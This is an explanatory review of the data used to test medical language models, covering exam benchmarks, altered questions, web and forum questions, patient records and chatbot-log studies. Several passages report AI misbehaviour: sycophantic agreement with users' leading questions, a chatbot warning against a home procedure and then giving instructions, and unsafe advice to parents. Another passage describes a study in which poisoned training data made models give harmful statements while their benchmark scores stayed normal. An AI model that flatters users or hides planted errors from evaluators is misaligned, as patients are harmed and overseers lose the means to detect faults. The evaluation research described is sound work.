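# Data sources for evaluating the trustworthiness of medical large language models

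## Trustworthiness tests and the kinds of data they use

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Some developers train models specifically for medicine, but doctors and patients also put medical questions to general models such as those behind ChatGPT, and researchers test both. Medical uses include answering health questions, suggesting diagnoses, summarising records and drafting letters. Before a hospital relies on a model for these tasks, it needs to know how often the model makes mistakes and of what kind. Researchers find this out by giving the model test material and scoring its output. The material may be taken from exam papers, search engines or real patients' files, or made up by a writer, and this choice largely determines which mistakes the test can reveal.

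### The six qualities

"Trustworthiness" covers several properties that these tests measure. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Trustworthiness of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Aljohani, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides it into truthfulness, safety, privacy, robustness, fairness and explainability.

Truthfulness means that a model's statements are accurate. A truthful model gives the correct maximum daily dose of paracetamol and does not invent a clinical trial to support it. Safety means avoiding output that could lead to harm. A safe model tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance instead of suggesting an antacid. Privacy means keeping information about identifiable people confidential, so a model trained on clinic notes should not tell one user that another has HIV.

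Robustness means that a model's answers stay the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a question about insulin should get the same answer when the user misspells the drug's name. Robustness also includes resistance to deliberate attack. Fairness means that two patients with the same fracture who differ only in race get the same advice on pain relief. Explainability means that a doctor can see how a model reached its output. If the model suggests kidney failure, for example, it should point to the blood results that support this.

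These qualities overlap. The survey by Aljohani and colleagues adopts a definition of safety under which models "do not answer questions that can harm patients or healthcare providers". A model that refuses every question would meet this definition. Clinicians also worry about bad advice in response to harmless questions, and about errors that counting refusals would miss, both of commission (recommending something inappropriate) and of omission (failing to recommend something the patient needs). The survey's definition of robustness includes unbiased output, which most people would consider part of fairness.

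Researchers test some of these qualities far more than others. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 studies from a January 2025 search. It classed 57.9% of them as testing accuracy, 37.7% fairness, 6.9% robustness, 6.1% explainability and 0.8% (two studies) privacy. The shares for fairness and explainability are probably too high, because the reviewers sorted studies by keyword. They counted words such as "concise" and "comprehensive" towards fairness, though these have little to do with how a model treats different groups, and they counted "readability" towards explainability.

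### The parts of a test item

A test consists of items, and each item has an input, a standard for judging the response, and a rule that a grader uses to turn that judgement into a score. The input is what the model receives, such as a question, a conversation so far, or a hospital note with an instruction. The standard is either a reference answer, which states the correct response, or a rubric, which lists criteria that a good response should meet. A benchmark is a reusable set of items with its scoring rules.

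Multiple-choice exam questions are easy to grade. In MedQA, a widely used collection built from medical licensing exams, a short program can check whether the model chose the reference answer. Free-text responses take more work. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of medical benchmarks, lists multi-turn scenarios graded against clinicians' rubrics, where a physician or a model grader (a second language model) must check each response against each criterion.

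Older automatic measures compare a response's wording with that of a reference text, which is a poor guide to medical quality. For example, "Stop the tablets before surgery" and "Do not stop the tablets before surgery" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record*, found 35 different automatic language measures in use across 196 studies of real health records. Only three of those studies compared such measures with expert judgement, and none of the measures tracked it. Stanford HAI's article *Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024) describes the drawbacks of expert marking in one study, where physicians spent many hours judging responses to instructions about real records and their agreement was difficult to assess.

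A score also means less if the test items or their answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. A model trained on textbooks that describe a drug interaction has learned some pharmacology, but one trained on the exam question and its answer key may simply reproduce the key, in which case its score will overstate what it can do with a new patient. The risk grows as a published test ages, because developers collect training text from the same internet where the test is posted.

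*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid contamination by building questions from recent published case reports and replacing them twice a year. The set has 6,605 questions on 1,407 cases, and the best of 26 models reached a case accuracy of 35.7%. The questions also follow a patient through the whole course of care and include images, which makes them harder than most exam questions, so this figure alone does not measure contamination.

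### One question in five forms

May someone who takes warfarin also take ibuprofen? The five items that follow are an illustration and come from no real test.

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and people take it to prevent strokes and dangerous clots. Ibuprofen, a common painkiller sold without prescription, hinders the blood cells that start a clot and can damage the stomach lining. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The usual advice is to avoid ibuprofen unless the doctor who prescribes the warfarin agrees, and to consider paracetamol for ordinary pain.

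As an exam question, the item describes a 68-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat and a painful knee who has been prescribed warfarin. It lists four painkillers, and the correct choice is paracetamol. This tests whether the model can apply its knowledge of warfarin's interactions with painkillers when the question supplies every relevant fact and almost nothing else. The model doesn't have to come up with the answer itself and has no reason to ask for more information.

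A search query such as "warfarin ibuprofen ok" comes with no answer options and no patient details. The model must infer what the person wants to know, answer clearly and add the one or two warnings that matter. The reference answer could be a pharmacist's short reply. Such an item mainly tests truthfulness when there is little context, and it also tests robustness if the tester adds misspelt copies.

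A forum post is longer and messier. A woman writes that her father is on "blood thinners", that he has taken Advil for his back all week and feels much better, and that his gums now bleed when he brushes his teeth. She asks whether he needs a new toothbrush. The model has to recognise Advil as ibuprofen, notice that "blood thinners" might not mean warfarin, and identify the bleeding as the important detail even though she asks only about the toothbrush.

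A rubric suits this item better than a single reference answer. It might award 5 points for advising the father to stop the ibuprofen and speak to a doctor or pharmacist promptly, 4 for treating the bleeding gums as a possible warning sign, and 3 for asking which blood thinner he takes. It might deduct 6 for telling him to stop the blood thinner. A response that meets the first two criteria scores 9 out of 12, or 75%. If it also tells him to stop the blood thinner, it scores 3, or 25%. The size of the deduction is a medical judgement about which mistake is worse, and a different panel could well set it differently.

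An invented conversation gives the tester control over every detail. For example, a user says in her first message that she takes warfarin, talks about her holiday for several turns, and then asks what to take for a headache. When the model advises against ibuprofen, she replies that her pharmacist said it was fine. This conversation tests whether the model uses an early fact much later and whether it gives way under pressure. The tester can also test fairness by making a second copy in which only the user's name or standard of English changes. However, the user in an invented conversation behaves as the writer imagines patients behave.

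The last version uses a patient's record and doesn't ask about the drug combination. The medication list shows warfarin, and eleven pages later a nurse has noted that the patient "takes ibuprofen from the supermarket for back pain". The model is asked to draft a discharge letter. A model that knows the pharmacology may still write a fluent letter that doesn't mention the combination, an error of omission that the other four versions can't catch in this form. The standard for a correct letter is also less certain, because the nurse's note may be two years old, or a specialist may have accepted the risk and prescribed a drug to protect the stomach.

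In *Beyond MedQA*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify medical tests by the clinical background the model receives and the clinical question it must answer. They argue that tests get harder as both come closer to real care. The exam version has a tidy background and a closed question, and the record version has neither. The scheme leaves out where the text came from, though, so it wouldn't distinguish a real record from an invented one that was just as long and disorderly.

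### What the data labels mix together

The survey by Aljohani and colleagues sorts data by type. They searched sources including PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and the large machine-learning conferences, concentrating on work published after 2021, and found 30,595 papers. After removing duplicates, they narrowed these to 69 that dealt specifically with one or more of the six qualities in healthcare. They revised the survey in September 2025 and published it in conference proceedings that November, but the labels discussed here come from the first version, released in February 2025.

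That version has a table of 41 datasets, which gives each one's content, task and data type, and the qualities it serves. It uses six data types: public text corpora, private datasets, real-world data, synthetic data, text scraped from the web, and collections that experts curated for a particular field.

The surveyed studies use different data to test different qualities. Tests of truthfulness need statements that can be verified, so researchers use exam questions and public health claims that they can check against published evidence. To test robustness, they often alter existing exam questions, which gives them an original and a changed version to compare. Fairness tests need patients who match in everything except the group they belong to, and such pairs are far easier to write than to find in a hospital. Safety tests need harmful requests, which researchers mostly have to invent. MedSafetyBench,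 for instance, contains 1,800 harmful medical queries, and language models wrote much of its text. Privacy tests need information that could leak, such as names and dates in clinical notes. Explainability tests need written reasons to compare with the model's own.

The six labels are less helpful. The table labels MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records from Boston, as both "public text corpora" and "real-world data". Only one dataset is labelled "private", and none is labelled "web-scraped", although several consist of text from websites. A reader relying on the labels would wrongly conclude that none of this research depends on web text.

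The labels mix two properties of a dataset: who or what produced the text ("real-world" or "synthetic") and who may see it ("public" or "private"). Every dataset has both properties, so two labels can correctly apply to the same one.

Recording origin and access separately is clearer. Test data have four types of origin: curated data, which experts wrote, selected or annotated; web text; synthetic data; and patient records. Access is open to anyone, gated (outsiders need approval and must sign conditions of use), or private to the holder. MIMIC-III consists of patient records with gated access, and MedQA consists of curated data with open access. Most other combinations also exist. For example, a search company's logs are private web text, and made-up conversations that a developer never publishes are private synthetic data. Exam questions that a benchmark's makers keep unpublished so that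 nobody can train a model on them form a held-out set, which is curated and private.

Where a test item comes from mainly affects which failures it can expose, as the five warfarin items suggest. Who can access the item affects whether contamination is likely, whether other researchers can check a result, and whether a patient's confidentiality is at stake. Keeping an exam question private protects the score from contamination but does not make the question more like a consultation.

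A single test item can also combine data of different origins. The cases in *LiveClin* come from journal reports that doctors wrote about real patients. A language model then helped turn the reports into questions, in a process that involved 239 physicians. Labeling the result "real" or "synthetic" omits most of this history, so it helps to ask separately where the input and the reference answer came from.

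### How much testing uses patient data

A systematic review of 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024, summarised by Stanford HAI, found that 5% of them, or about 26, tested a model on data from real patient care. This was the standard figure for some years. The other studies used exam questions, invented cases and questions written by specialists. Of all the studies, 95.4% measured accuracy and 15.8% looked at fairness, bias or toxicity.

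That figure is now out of date. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (about 23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks.

The 5% and 23% figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier review admitted preprints and the later one did not, and the two may have defined "real patient data" differently. Some growth is still certain, since Du and colleagues found 196 studies from 2023 and most of 2024 that used original health records, not synthetic or summarised ones. These studies cover a narrow range of work. Of the 196, 62.2% concerned decision support for clinicians and only 5.1% concerned communication with patients, so research on real records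 rarely covers questions like the daughter's about her father's gums.

Researchers can run a model on old records without the output affecting any patients, so a study that uses patient data did not necessarily involve the model in anyone's care. Chen and colleagues found only 19 prospective randomised trials, which assign participants to different conditions by chance and follow what happens, among the 1,048 studies. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. Models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had.

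In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of 187 eye care studies, 25.7% of the studies did not describe their methods well enough for the reviewers to tell what kind of data they used. Another 24.1% used real patient data, close to the figure for medicine as a whole.

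## The case for exam questions and expert-annotated texts

Doctors must pass a licensing exam before treating patients because someone who doesn't know which drugs interact will eventually hurt somebody. People test language models on exam questions for the same reason. A model needs medical knowledge to be safe, and an exam is a quick way to check whether it has that knowledge, although a model that passes may still be unsafe.

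Curated data are also practical because the right answer exists before any model sees the question and is usually in the textbooks. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MedQA, two physicians checked a sample of 100 English questions against 18 medical textbooks and found enough evidence to answer 88.

Medical tests are cheap to run when a program can score the answers. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models through openly available medical tests, 19 of which a program can score. Running all 19 on gpt-oss 120b, an open model from OpenAI, cost about $11 in computing time. Free text costs far more to mark. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), whose MedHELM suite includes 13 tests with free-text answers, estimated that the model graders alone could cost $770 to $960 for each model tested.

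A scoring program also scores the same answer the same way every time, and MedQA's test questions have stayed the same since 2020, so researchers can compare this year's models with those of six years ago. However, many studies don't repeat their tests, although a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, reviewed 142 studies from the first nine months of 2023. Of the 62 that used exam questions, 47 made no repeat measurements. Scoring programs can also make mistakes. Warner and colleagues found that theirs marked some correct answers wrong because the model had written a paragraph instead of a letter, and they had to write a more tolerant program.

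### How experts build the sets

The main sets differ in size and format, and in which of the six qualities they can test.

| Set | Size | Format | Qualities it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English part) | 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them for testing | Four options | Truthfulness; robustness and fairness if altered |
| MedMCQA | 193,155 questions, 6,150 for testing | Four options, with explanations | Truthfulness, explainability |
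| PubMedQA | 1,000 expert-labelled questions, 500 for testing | Yes, no or maybe, from a research abstract | Truthfulness |
| BioASQ 2026 | 280 new test questions, 5,729 older ones for training | Yes/no, a name, a list or a paragraph | Truthfulness, explainability |
| SciFact | 1,409 claims, 300 for testing | Supported, refuted or no information, with the sentences that justify the label | Truthfulness, explainability |
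| i2b2 2014 | 1,304 notes on 296 patients | Identifying details marked in the text | Privacy |
| n2c2 2018 | 505 discharge summaries | Drugs and side effects marked in the text | Truthfulness |

MedQA's questions come from real and mock licensing exams that anyone could read online. The English part follows the United States exam, and another 34,251 questions come from mainland China and 14,123 from Taiwan. To stay within fair-use law, the team shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each American question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Nearly all the American questions describe a patient. Warner and colleagues estimate that about 2% of them test simple recall, compared with about 70% in the Chinese sets.

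Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) built MedMCQA from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Its questions average about 13 words, compared with roughly 117 in MedQA. They took the training questions from mock exams and the test questions from real ones, and dropped test questions that closely resembled another question in the set. They also excluded questions that needed an image or a table. A keyword filter excluded any question containing the word "India", which may have removed some questions about local disease.

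The Google study *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) combined these two sets with PubMedQA and six medical and biological subjects from MMLU, a general collection of exam questions. Together they form the expert part of MultiMedQA, whose other three sets contain questions from the public.

PubMedQA tests how well a model reads evidence. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built it from research papers whose titles are questions, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces irregular heartbeats afterwards. The model must answer the question from the abstract with its conclusion removed. Two medical students set the reference answers, one after reading the conclusion and the other without it. They discussed each disagreement and dropped the question if they couldn't settle it.

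One person scored 78.0% on PubMedQA, so its answers are less settled than those of a licensing exam. Each reference answer is also based on one study's conclusion. If later trials overturned that study, a model could give a medically correct answer and still be marked wrong.

BioASQ, an annual competition launched in 2012, addresses the ageing of test questions by adding new ones each year. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of 280 new questions in four batches, two weeks apart. For each question, experts had marked the relevant papers and passages and written a paragraph-length answer, plus a short exact answer where the question allowed one. In a related task called Synergy, experts ask about developing topics without knowing whether their questions can be answered yet. They read what the systems find and mark a question as ready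 to answer only when the evidence is sufficient. Synergy had only 66 questions in 2026, but it shows that curated data can also cover unsettled topics.

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, built SciFact for checking scientific claims. Annotators took sentences in which one paper cites another and rewrote them as short claims. Other annotators judged whether the cited abstract supported each claim, refuted it or lacked the information to decide, and marked the sentences that justified their verdict. Because papers mostly cite work that agrees with them, an expert negated existing claims to obtain refuted ones. On 232 claim-abstract pairs that two people judged independently, agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No claim in SciFact has both a supporting and a refuting abstract. The team found such conflicts when they tested claims about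 COVID-19, which suggests that the literature contains more conflicting evidence than SciFact does.

Annotated clinical notes are patient records in which only the labels are curated. The best-known sets come from i2b2 and its successor n2c2, a long-running series of competitions, and access to them is restricted. For the 2014 competition, annotators marked names, dates, places and other identifying details, and the organisers replaced these with invented ones. Models must find the identifying details, so this is one of the few curated sets relevant to privacy. Nentidis and colleagues describe a newer Greek set of 3,000 cardiology discharge letters, to which models must assign diagnostic codes.

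Experts' explanations can be used to test a model's explainability, but scoring the model's explanations against them is hard. In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) compared six models' explanations with reference explanations from two public medical datasets. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave a blank explanation 0.31 out of 1. It gave 0.88 to nonsense about computing when the expert had written about rib fractures and opioids. The team therefore multiplied the similarity by a weight, calculated by raising the share of the explanation's medical terms that also appear in the expert's to the power 0.2. If half the terms match, the weight is 0.87. The nonsense had no matching terms, so its score fell to 0.

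Explanations were also scored for faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect how the model actually reached its answer. In one example, an explanation from the model Gemma 7B scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness, so a doctor reading it would probably have trusted it too much.

Fairness tests can also start from exam questions, because most clinical vignettes state the patient's age and sex, and a tester can vary such details. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023) used the English part of MedQA to study how demographic details affect models' answers.

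### Altered questions

A model may get a question right by working out the answer or by recognising a familiar pattern. Researchers try to tell which by changing the questions in ways that should not trouble a competent doctor.

In the exam question about the man on warfarin with a painful knee, the three wrong options might all be anti-inflammatory drugs. If "none of the other answers" replaced paracetamol, the right answer, a doctor would rule out the three drugs and choose the fourth option. A model that has only learned to link warfarin and pain with paracetamol could not use that link to find the answer.

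Bedi, Jiang and colleagues made this change to MedQA questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Of 100 questions, they kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points (a net six questions), and Llama 3.3 70B lost about 38 (a net 26 questions). DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least.

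These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and 68 questions is a small sample. The unfamiliar format may also explain some of the drop, since licensing exams rarely offer "none of the other answers" as an option. But a 38-point drop would be unlikely if the model had been ruling out wrong answers on medical grounds.

Med-HALT (2023), from the same team as MedMCQA, had already tried a similar substitution. The set is designed to expose made-up answers and was run on models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Another part, the false confidence test, presents a randomly chosen option as the correct answer to a question, and the model must judge whether it is. Med-HALT also includes memory tests, in which the model has to identify published papers.

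Warner and colleagues included 11,076 Med-HALT questions in their 2026 suite. When they let the gpt-oss models reason for longer, scores rose on nearly every test, but not on PubMedQA or Med-HALT's "none of the above" questions. This does not fit well with the 2025 result, where the reasoning models did best, and it suggests that longer reasoning alone does not solve the problem.

BiasMedQA (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2024) leaves the answer options unchanged and adds a misleading sentence to each of MedQA's 1,273 test questions. Each added sentence imitates one of seven biases, most of them known from studies of doctors. For recency bias, for instance, it mentions a recent patient with similar symptoms who turned out to have one of the wrong diagnoses. GPT-4 was the most resistant of the six models tested. Llama 2 70B and PMC Llama, a model trained for medicine, were affected most.

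In MedFuzz (Ness and colleagues, 2024), a second language model, the attacker, alters exam questions by adding details about the patient, such as income or background, that should not change the correct answer. If the tested model still answers correctly, the attacker revises the question and tries again. The accuracy of models of GPT-4's generation fell as the number of attempts grew. Because the attacker gets repeated attempts, the resulting score is not comparable with an ordinary exam score. The method also relies on the attacker to keep the original answer correct, and a clinician has to check that it did.

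The simplest alteration is to reorder the answer options. Warner and colleagues tested this on models available at the end of 2025, using question sets that included M-ARC, 100 questions written to catch inflexible reasoning. Grok 4's best and worst scores on M-ARC differed by 11 points when the order changed and by 2 when it stayed the same. GPT-5.1 was steadier, with gaps of 5 and 3 points respectively. Smaller models were generally more sensitive to order than larger ones.

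### Scores near the ceiling

The best method that Jin, Pan and colleagues tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English MedQA questions correctly. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 67.6% in 2022. By 2025 Bedi and colleagues put models' accuracy on exams such as MedQA at about 99%, and Warner and colleagues now describe MultiMedQA as mostly saturated, meaning that the leading models have little room to improve their scores.

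A saturated test cannot rank the best models. With 1,273 questions and an accuracy of 97%, chance in the choice of questions accounts for about one percentage point either way, so a model that scores 98% is not clearly better than one that scores 97%. Some questions are also flawed. A physician who reviewed a sample for Warner and colleagues found MedQA items that refer to a missing photograph or heart tracing, and some exam answer keys contain errors. A model that scores 100% must have guessed the answers to some of these questions or seen them before.

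MedQA is still useful for weaker models. The average MedQA score across all the models in *Medmarks* was 78.4%. A hospital that wants to keep its data on its own computers may well choose a small model, or compress a larger one to fit, and it needs to know how much medical knowledge is lost as a result. Warner and colleagues found almost no loss from moderate compression and a small, consistent loss from stronger compression.

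A high score also makes the altered questions more informative. If a model answers the original question correctly but the altered version wrongly, it is unlikely to have failed because it lacked the medical knowledge.

Harder exams can restore some room for scores to improve. MedXpertQA tests specialist knowledge with about ten options per question, and the models in *Medmarks* averaged only 24% on it. The history of MedQA suggests that this room will disappear as models improve.

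Saturation matters more because the exams cannot be relied on to catch a model that has gone wrong. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues found that models trained on text containing a small amount of medical misinformation produced more harmful statements, yet scored as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on clean text. Aljohani and colleagues cite a separate study in which changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, planted lasting medical errors while its overall performance held up.

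A likely reason is that a general exam has few questions on any one topic, and a model can pick the right option from a list but still repeat a falsehood when it writes freely. This weakens the case for exams as a safety check, since a model that scores well may still make serious errors on particular subjects. A low score is still good grounds for rejecting a model.

### What an exam question leaves out

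The writer of an exam question has already done much of a doctor's work by supplying the patient's history, deciding which facts matter, choosing the tests and summarizing the case in a paragraph. Some questions include a distracting detail or two, but the longest in the English part of MedQA is only about a page (530 words and punctuation marks), so these questions don't test whether a model can find one nurse's remark in a long record.

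The model also cannot request missing information. If the question doesn't mention kidney function, the model must choose a drug without it, whereas a careful doctor would look it up first. The MedQA items with missing photographs have the same problem by accident. The best response would be to say that the picture is missing, but the scoring program would mark that response wrong.

Doing nothing is often the right medical decision, for example when a child has a mild viral infection. In an exam, it is correct only if the question writer listed it as an option. Some newer question sets try to allow for restraint. MetaMedQA, a 1,373-question set included in *Medmarks*, has answer options for expressing uncertainty and some questions that have no answer.

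Choosing an option is also much easier than writing safe advice. Singhal and colleagues showed this with Flan-PaLM, which had set the MedQA record in 2022. Clinicians rated 29.7% of its long answers to consumers' questions as potentially harmful, compared with 6.5% of answers written by clinicians. After the model was tuned further on a few examples of good answers, the figure fell to 5.8%. A few examples cannot teach a model much medicine, so most of the harmful answers probably came from how it responded rather than from gaps in its knowledge.

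Much of the work that hospitals want from models doesn't resemble an exam. According to Bedi and colleagues, around 64% of evaluations in healthcare dealt only with licensing exams and diagnostic tasks. The neglected work they list includes discharge instructions, replies to patients' messages, billing codes and letters asking an insurer to approve a treatment.

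## The case for questions and claims from the web

The main reason to test models on text from the public is that test writers can't fully imitate how people ask about their health. Exam writers pick out the relevant facts, but people who type a health question into a chatbot often don't know which facts matter. They use their own words, leave things out and sometimes start from a false belief. A doctor who writes test questions can imitate some of this, but can't foresee every detail people will omit or every myth they have picked up.

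In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) studied how people ask chatbots health questions. They filtered two large public logs of chatbot use, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, down to about 11,000 health conversations in English. The average user message was 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far shorter than a typical MedQA question. About 23% of the messages that asked for a treatment recommendation were leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for the user's condition. Models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so a leading question is risky when the user is wrong. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions, and both judged the suggested treatment inappropriate in 18 of them. In one conversation, a user wanted to perform a procedure on their child at home. The model replied that only professionals should do it, but then gave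 instructions.

Other users left decisive information out of their questions. One asked how to lower a laboratory value and mentioned only later that a clinician had said it was genetic and that nothing could be done about it.

Models give worse medical advice when users describe their symptoms incompletely. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) compared chats that users steered with chats in which the model first interviewed the user about their symptoms. The interviews led to substantially better diagnoses, although the team could check the diagnoses only against users' own reports of what was wrong. In a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios to work through, some of them with a chatbot's help. The illnesses were invented, but participants described them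 in their own words. According to American Family Physician's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, participants often gave the chatbot too little information for a diagnosis, and small changes in wording frequently led to very different advice.

### Searches, forum posts and health claims

Text from the public reaches researchers by several routes.

| Set | Size | Origin of the text | Standard for judging a response |
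|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | 3,375 questions | Search-engine suggestions | None |
| MASH-QA | 3,491 test questions | WebMD, a health information site | Passages from the site's articles |
| MedRedQA | 5,099 test questions | Reddit's AskDocs forum | A verified professional's reply |
| PubHealthTab | Just under 2,000 claims | Public health claims that fact-checkers examined | A table of evidence and a verdict |
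| HealthVer | 14,330 pairs of claim and evidence | Search results about COVID-19 | A passage from a scientific paper and a verdict |
| HealthChat-11K | About 11,000 conversations | Public chatbot logs | None |

To make HealthSearchQA, Singhal and colleagues entered medical conditions and symptoms into a search engine and collected the common questions it displayed, such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" Many people want answers to these questions, but a search suggestion includes almost no information about the person searching. The dataset has no reference answers, so someone qualified has to judge every response. The team also used two older sets of questions from the public that do have reference answers: LiveQA, whose 104 test questions came from people who wrote to the US National Library of Medicine, and MedicationQA, which has 674 questions about drugs. They chose not to score models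 against those answers because many came from librarians or automated tools.

Forum posts are longer. On AskDocs, people describe a health problem and volunteers reply, and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are doctors or nurses. MedRedQA draws on AskDocs posts from July 2013 to April 2022, some of which contain a lot of clinical detail. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of consumer health questions and found 2,344 questions with more than one kind of objective data, such as a blood result and a scan, and 91.5% of these came from MedRedQA.

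*MedRedFlag* is a set of 1,103 MedRedQA questions that rest on a false assumption, each with a physician's reply that redirects the person who asked. For 100 of them, physicians also specified what would count as accepting the assumption. Testers can therefore measure whether a model challenges false assumptions, which ordinary exam questions rarely require. A pipeline based on GPT-5 built the set and physicians validated it, so it probably has too few false assumptions that GPT-5 would overlook.

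PubHealthTab and HealthVer contain claims instead of questions, and the model must decide whether the evidence supports each one. SciFact uses the same task, but its claims come from sentences that scientists wrote. HealthVer's claims are ones a member of the public would find when searching for information about COVID-19. Aljohani and colleagues describe the evidence in PubHealthTab as noisy, as is the information people find online. PubHealthTab and HealthVer both date from the pandemic years, and later research may have changed the correct verdict on some claims.

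### Physicians' verdicts on chatbot answers

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, used search questions to compare the safety of four chatbots. They took 91 questions from HealthSearchQA and collected another 131 by the same method, focusing on children's and women's health. All 222 are requests for advice, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever.

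In late 2024 the team typed each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (Llama 3.0 for the first 15 questions). Fifteen physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. For each question, one physician graded all four answers. An answer was "problematic" if it fell below the standard of a board-certified doctor in the relevant specialty, and "unsafe" if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

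The physicians judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. The share of unsafe answers was lowest for Claude (5.0%) and highest for GPT-4o (13.5%), with Llama at 13.1%. Several answers recommended giving babies water, which can kill a young infant. GPT-4o suggested gently shaking a child's head to get playdough out of an ear.

The chatbots' most common fault was not asking about the patient. All four did badly on a question about bleeding in pregnancy. The likely causes depend on how far along the pregnancy is, which the question left out and an exam question would have included.

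These results are careful, but the sample is narrow. With only one physician per question, it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed. The questions are search suggestions with correct spelling and grammar, so they are tidier than what patients type into a chatbot. The chatbots are also about two years old now. Draelos and colleagues estimated more than two million unsafe answers a month by applying the 5% rate to 43 million questions. That estimate is shaky because 43 million is the number of people in the United States who ask at least once a month, and the 5% rate comes from advice-seeking questions, which the team picked because they carry the most risk.

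The study has no human comparison either. Draelos and colleagues expect that doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, since they can usually see the patient or the record. Doctors who had only the question may not do much better than the best chatbot. Singhal and colleagues' finding that 6.5% of clinicians' answers were potentially harmful suggests the same, though it comes from a different scale.

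### Logs of real chatbot use

Draelos and colleagues used search questions because they had no access to a set of real health chats, though companies have many of them. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026. Software first removed names, addresses and other identifying details. A language model then wrote a short English summary of each conversation, and the researchers worked from the summaries without reading the originals.

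General health information accounted for over 40% of the conversations. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or the care of a condition, and in one in seven of those the user asked about someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. Questions about symptoms and emotional health were more common in the evening and at night, when clinics are closed. In 12.8% of the symptom conversations, the user asked for an explanation of laboratory or imaging results.

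Test developers could use these proportions to decide what to include. They don't show whether Copilot's advice was safe, because the team didn't grade the answers. The summaries also remove the user's wording, which is the main benefit of testing with text from the public.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, graded ChatGPT's answers to health questions. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. A model grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each answer from 1 (most dangerous) to 7. Each conversation took the score of its worst answer and counted as high-risk if it scored 3 or below. The share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. Of the conversations about managing a condition, 40% to 48% were high-risk, compared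 with 8% to 12% of those about general information.

The grader then rescored 5,657 of the conversations using a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, with the largest rise in fitness advice. For example, a fasting plan that suits a healthy adult may harm someone with an ulcer. No collection of single questions could have exposed this kind of error. However, the model may not have had access to the earlier chats when it answered.

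No clinician graded these conversations. One of the two researchers read 128 that the grader had marked high-risk and found a specific fault in every one, but a reader who looks for a fault in a flagged answer will usually find one. Scoring each conversation by its worst answer also makes long conversations look riskier. The researchers found that the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, but this may be because newer models keep people talking longer. For the same reasons, the rate of about one in five cannot be compared with the 5% to 13% that physicians found for single answers.

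### What the text leaves out

A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain can take their blood pressure and order an electrocardiogram, but someone replying to a forum post has only the post. Even when the post includes a test result, the poster has chosen which result to mention and may have copied it wrongly.

The eventual diagnosis is usually missing too, because most people who ask about a lump on a forum never report what it was. The physician's reply in MedRedQA is therefore an opinion based on the same incomplete account that the model receives, and a high score means agreement with a physician who may have been wrong. Chat logs don't include a physician's reply, so someone has to judge the answers afterwards.

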